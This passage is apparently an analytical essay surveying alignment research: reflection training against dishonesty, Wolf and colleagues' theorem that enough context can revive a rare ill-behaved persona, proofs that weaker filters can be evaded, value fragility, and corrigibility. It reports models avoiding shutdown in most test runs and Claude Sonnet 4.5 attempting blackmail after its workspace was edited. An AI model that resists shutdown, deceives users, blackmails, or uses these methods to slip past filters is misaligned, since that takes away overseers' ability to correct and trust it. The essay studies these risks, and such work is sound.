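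The workspace might still be a good place to change a model's values. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pause and reflect on the principles involved, and trained it only on those reflections, not on its behaviour in the tasks. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise its work after a software bug had been fabricated earlier in the transcript. In another, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. An automatic grader scored dishonesty from 0 to 1.

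| Test | Original model | After reflection training | Original, ethical words removed | Trained, ethical words removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The last two columns show the scores after the researchers removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection from the workspace. On the first test, this cancelled almost all of the improvement, so the new honesty seems to have depended on a fairly small set of directions. This is the best evidence here that a trained change in behaviour can be localised. On the second test, removing the directions made both models worse, but the trained model was still 0.25 better than the original, so much of its improvement must have come from somewhere else. The scores measure only honesty, so they don't show whether the training affected the model's abilities.

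An observer who sees only a model's answers can mistake a changed belief in its workspace for a changed value. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a company's emails and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never tried blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in its workspace. When the researchers removed them, it tried blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The edit had weakened its belief that the emails were staged without changing its attitude to blackmail, and in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

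Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all of a model's strategic thinking passes through the workspace. Claude can continue a Spanish text in Spanish even after researchers have changed the workspace's record of the language to French, because it has had so much training in writing Spanish that it no longer needs to use the record. A bad habit that training reinforced often enough might bypass the workspace in the same way, so finding no unwanted goal there is only weak evidence that the network doesn't have one.

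## Can alignment be robust without a single objective to align?

Developers can make an unwanted behaviour rare without being able to show that it is gone. Because a language model's behaviour depends on the text it is given, something it almost never does in ordinary use may become likely after an unusual prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) formalises this concern as a theorem.

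### How context can revive a rare tendency

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s).$$

Here *s* is a whole stretch of text, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. Once the model has read *s*, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

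Bayes' rule applies here too, but the evidence is the text the model reads in use instead of its training examples. Text more typical of the ill-behaved part increases that part's weight.

Suppose the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by *e*, or about 2.7. It reaches even odds after about 14 sentences, because *e*¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. If developers make it a thousand times rarer, it needs only about 7 more sentences.

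The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part has some positive weight and behaves badly whatever it reads. It also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved part adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. Then there is a text of about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

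sentences after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. Behaviour is scored from −1 to 1, and ε is the remaining gap in the score. With β = 1, a weight of one in a million and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 18 sentences.

Some common defences increase the amount of text a user needs to draw out bad behaviour, but they don't make it impossible. A fixed instruction to behave well adds to this amount, and longer instructions add more. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user needs more text to outweigh them. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best adds about 7 sentences when β = 1, the same increase as making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer.

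Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, now an old model. They estimated that about three sentences would make it disagreeable, and its behaviour did deteriorate at roughly that length. They also estimated that β was five times larger after post-training than before, and conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. Suppose training cuts the weight of the ill-behaved part from one in a hundred to one in a million, but raises β from 1 to 5. The text needed to bring that part to even odds then shrinks from 4.6 sentences to 2.8. The researchers' estimates are rough because they used a separately trained stand-in for the ill-behaved part, which nobody can extract from a real model.

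### Where real systems may escape the theorem

According to the paper's abstract, for any behaviour a model has a positive probability of showing, some prompt can trigger it. Critics object that this is too broad. A model could ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence one time in a million. No prompt could make bad sentences more likely, even though their probability is positive. The paper's theorem doesn't apply to this model, because no part of the model is bad all the time.

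A real model may also let a character change partway through a text. Suppose the character had an 80% chance of starting afresh, with the original weights, before each sentence. The evidence would fade faster than it accumulated, and in the example above the weight of the ill-behaved part would never reach twice its starting value. If the chance were 10%, its weight would still pass one half after about 16 sentences. Real models may lie between these cases, since Lu and colleagues found that how well a model stayed in character depended mostly on the latest message.

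The theorem also applies only to a model with fixed weights that people influence through text. Limiting the input's length could in theory protect a model whose ill-behaved part was rare enough. The theorem does not cover methods that act on the activations, such as activation capping, and Wolf and colleagues recommend more work on such methods. Their guarantee concerns only the model's next sentence, so a long plan would need a different way of scoring behaviour.

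I think the theorem is best read as a warning that a low average rate of bad behaviour doesn't make a model resistant to pressure if the model accumulates evidence about which character to play. Resistance to pressure is one of the three demands of robust alignment. The theorem doesn't show that meeting it requires a single objective. A model with many values would also avoid this problem, provided that no combination of those values amounted to a persistently ill-behaved part.

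### Putting the judgment outside the model

Developers might leave the model's own values alone and rely on a separate filter to block dangerous requests and answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this can't work for every model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some models for which any filter significantly faster than the model itself will fail to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses the difference in computing power to construct messages that take more computation to read than the filter has available.

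Filters on answers can fail too, even if they have more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Whether such a plan is harmful depends on its consequences, which may be hard to work out from the text. Ball and colleagues also prove limits on filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

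Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This resembles Taylor's view, but Taylor doubts that one mind can keep its values apart from its understanding, while Ball and colleagues consider two systems, one of which checks the other from outside. Their proofs therefore don't show that values and knowledge share the same weights.

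The proofs show only that some models defeat such filters, and Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct behave in a contrived way. A filter may still stop most ordinary misuse, and the proofs don't rule out monitors that read a model's activations. But the result counts against relying entirely on an outside judge with less computing power than the model, particularly as models become more capable. A judge as capable as the model would avoid this imbalance, but it would also need to be aligned.

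### How exact the values must be

If the model itself must have good values, it matters how close to right they have to be. *Value fragility* is the claim that if a powerful agent optimises the world very hard for slightly wrong values, the result will be nearly worthless when judged by the right ones. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values are fragile in this sense.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this happens. In its example, an agent controls two switches on a railway. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second train at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1.

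One of the paper's models of optimisation multiplies the starting probability of each outcome *x* by $e^{k g(x)}$, where *g*(*x*) is the agent's value for it and *k* is the agent's optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, more power has this effect:

| Optimising power *k* | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---:|---:|---:|
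| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The agent is wrong about only one of the four outcomes, but that error determines the result. Twenty switches would have about a million possible settings, and an error about one of them could still determine the result. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, permitting any error also permits values that lead to the worst outcome.

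People are safer from an agent with mistaken values when more outcomes would satisfy them. Suppose people consider 500 of 1,000 outcomes perfect. For an agent's values to guarantee the worst outcome, they must be wrong about at least 501 outcomes, because they have to underrate all 500 perfect ones and overrate the worst. An agent with a single error could still rate a disaster as highly as the perfect outcomes and choose it by chance.

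An agent can also care about everything people care about but make the wrong trade-offs. In another of the paper's examples, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it values an extra meal highly enough, it will give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. An AI would therefore need roughly the right weights on human values, as well as a complete list of them.

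Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic values can pass a test of agreement with human values, but they don't estimate how often training would produce such values. In their model of a continuous world, these values always exist, however strict the test. The proof constructs them by adding a narrow spike of high value at the worst outcome, and training may be unlikely to produce such a contrived spike.

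The argument also depends on very strong optimisation. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of honesty may act much like an honest one when choosing among ordinary answers, and differ seriously only when searching among extreme plans. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the search, for example with a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options. If one of 1,000 plans is a disaster that the agent rates highest, a maximiser always chooses it, but a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% chooses it 1% of the time. Over 100 such decisions, however, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

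Fragility applies most directly to an agent that has one fixed set of values and optimises for it without limit. A system without a single fixed set of values may therefore be safer while its values restrain one another. If Soares is right that a very capable system will eventually resolve the conflicts among its values, the problem will return when it does. Sharing power among several AI systems might not help, because all of them could have values that leave out something people need.

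Less powerful systems might not need an exact copy of human values. Grietzer points out that people can care about and help their friends without fully knowing what those friends want from life. Learning someone's values may also not be enough, since a system can understand them without caring about them.

### Bounded alignment

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a less exacting standard, under which a system's behaviour should almost always be acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it. Minai models the term on *bounded rationality*, the idea that real decision-makers choose reasonably well within their limits. He thinks people should expect no more of a generally intelligent machine than of a well-behaved person or a trained animal.

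Minai considers complete alignment impossible even in principle, because people disagree about values and no one can foresee every situation an autonomous system will meet. He also sees a trade-off between properties that make a system safe, such as obedience and transparency, and those that make it useful, such as creativity and lifelong learning, since a system that can devise its own plans can also devise harmful ones.

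That last point shows only that a useful system would have the ability to do harm. A surgeon has the skill to kill patients, but that doesn't make them adversaries. Minai's argument about learning is stronger. A system that keeps learning for years may lose the good habits its developers gave it.

Bounded alignment suits a system with many values, because it is a standard for behaviour and doesn't require a single objective behind it. A system meets the standard by behaving well in most new situations. The standard is much weaker against attackers, who will look for the exceptions that "almost always" allows. It also becomes less reassuring as systems take more actions. An agent whose actions are acceptable 99.99% of the time will do something unacceptable about once a day if it takes 10,000 actions a day. That may be tolerable if the worst it can do is send a badly worded email, but not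 if it can shut down a power station.

### Willingness to be corrected

People can tolerate more mistakes if they can correct the system that makes them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of *corrigibility*. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

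Corrigibility would help with all three demands of robust alignment, because people could repair failures that testing had missed. But it helps only if someone notices the failure before it causes irreversible harm. A corrigible system may have different values in different contexts, but it has to be corrigible in all of them, which brings back part of the problem corrigibility was meant to avoid. For example, a persona that accepted correction would be of little use if another persona took over whenever someone tried to correct the model.

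A test by Schlatter and colleagues illustrates how much context can matter. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When an instruction told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

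Thorstad doesn't think this is good evidence that capable systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The task involved no serious harm, the remaining resistance was mostly in one model, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by giving clearer instructions or explaining the reason for the shutdown. These objections are fair, but the models' compliance depended on the wording of the request, which is a weakness because models have to comply with shutdown in every context.

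Krakovna and Kramar also give a theoretical argument that training can't secure corrigibility in new situations. They consider an agent whose training leaves open what it values in situations it has never met. For each reward function that would make the agent accept shutdown in such a situation, they construct another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The new function agrees equally well with training but makes the agent avoid shutdown. If there are nine states the agent can keep returning to, and all these functions are equally likely, the agent has at most a one in ten chance of accepting shutdown.

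Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if albino snakes are new to them. Trained networks also generalise to similar cases. This is a good answer to the claim that a new situation makes resistance likely, but networks can still generalise wrongly, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

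### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley uses preferential gaps to dispute coherence theorems, and he also proposes building these gaps into agents. He wants an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, to avoid preventing or causing the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. He has proved that, under six assumptions, these aims conflict if the agent prefers an outcome in which it stays on to one in which it shuts down, or the reverse. An agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause it.

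Thorstad thinks an agent's respect for human wishes could avoid this result. His dog would like to eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly want to keep working unless someone tells it to stop. Whether it stops depends on how firmly it respects such requests, which developers would find hard to verify.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same amount of time before shutdown. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each shutdown time is when it chooses what to do.

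Suppose a cleaning robot earns 3 points a day, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off after the first day. Blocking the switch would take part of that day and lose the robot 1 point, but it would reduce the chance of being switched off to 10%. An ordinary maximiser would block the switch, because its expected total is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 points if it does and 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 if it doesn't. Thornley's robot compares the two plans separately for each length of time it might run. Leaving the switch alone earns more in both cases, 3 points against 2 over one day and 6 against 5 over two, so the robot has no reason to block it.

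In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents of this kind with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same game length over a series of short games. The agent can't tell which game in the series it is playing, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can within that length. The researchers interpret the random choice as a lack of preference between lengths.

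They measure neutrality by

$$-\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l),$$

where *L* is the length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer 90% of the time scores 0.47. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, judged separately for each length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger networks and language models. In April they reported that it roughly halved the probability that two language models would pay to influence when they were shut down. But in an update on 7 October 2026, they reported that the order of the options had partly driven some of the earlier language-model results. They repeated the experiments with bigger models, randomized the order of the options and had the models reason before each answer. They report that four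 retrained language models were neutral and useful in unfamiliar contexts. Agents trained with two standard reinforcement-learning methods were also 11% and 17% more useful than ordinary agents in unfamiliar game levels.

The gain in usefulness doesn't mean that the agents collect more reward overall. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or ten in a long one. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 5.5 coins, and one that always picks the long game gets ten, but both score the maximum for usefulness because they collect everything available in the time they have. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety, since a longer run often allows more useful work. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Some loss seems hard to avoid, though, because an agent that always values extra time for work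 also has a reason to keep itself running.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences it has to learn. People tell the robot both what they want done and whether to shut down. The paper requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task, so whether the robot should stop doesn't depend on how much someone values the work.

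Neutrality about shutdown helps only with the agent's own incentive to keep running. It might continue to help as agents become more capable, unless they fill the gaps in their preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts suggests they might. It doesn't make an agent behave well before someone shuts it down. A neutral agent could also resist a change to its goals if the change didn't affect how long it would run, because it still has preferences between options that keep it running for the same amount of time.

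### Repairing one failure at a time

Developers can also find and repair particular failures without deciding what the system values. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported mitigating all ten of the failures they targeted. This approach suits a system with no single objective, because each repair needs only a description of the bad behaviour and a way to test for it.

Repairing failures as they are found secures good behaviour only under the kinds of pressure that developers have already found. How well it works in new situations depends on whether the repairs generalise. If no failure occurs in 10,000 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and the trials provide little evidence about situations unlike the tests. The inoculation experiments are a reason for caution, because behaviour that seemed to have gone came back with a different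 prompt.

Repairs can also cause new failures. If each of ten repairs independently had a 5% chance of damaging something else, the chance of at least one new problem would be about 40%. Developers would have to rerun all their earlier tests after each repair, and repeat the whole process for each more capable model. If a repair made a bad tendency a thousand times rarer without eliminating it, Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests that a few well-chosen sentences might bring it back.

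### Where developers stand

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can combine several incomplete measures, so it doesn't have to identify a single objective. For example, a developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that monitors would catch misuse, and that operators could shut the system down.

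The strength of such a combination depends on how independently its parts fail. If three safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a million will get past all three, but if a shared weakness makes them all miss the same attacks, one in a hundred will. It is more reasonable to assume that failures are unrelated when accidents are the main danger than when a capable system is looking for a way around the safeguards.

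OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). A developer can limit harm this way without knowing whether the model had a consistent unwanted goal or behaved erratically, but withholding the model doesn't repair it.

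Researchers at the same company can judge the prospects for alignment quite differently. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in November 2025 that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. He was fairly positive about the models of the time, but worried about training on long tasks and about systems too capable for people to oversee directly. In January 2026 Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, wrote that alignment isn't solved but increasingly looks solvable. Both views are compatible with good behaviour in present models, and differ more over whether the methods that produced it will keep working once people can no longer check the results themselves.
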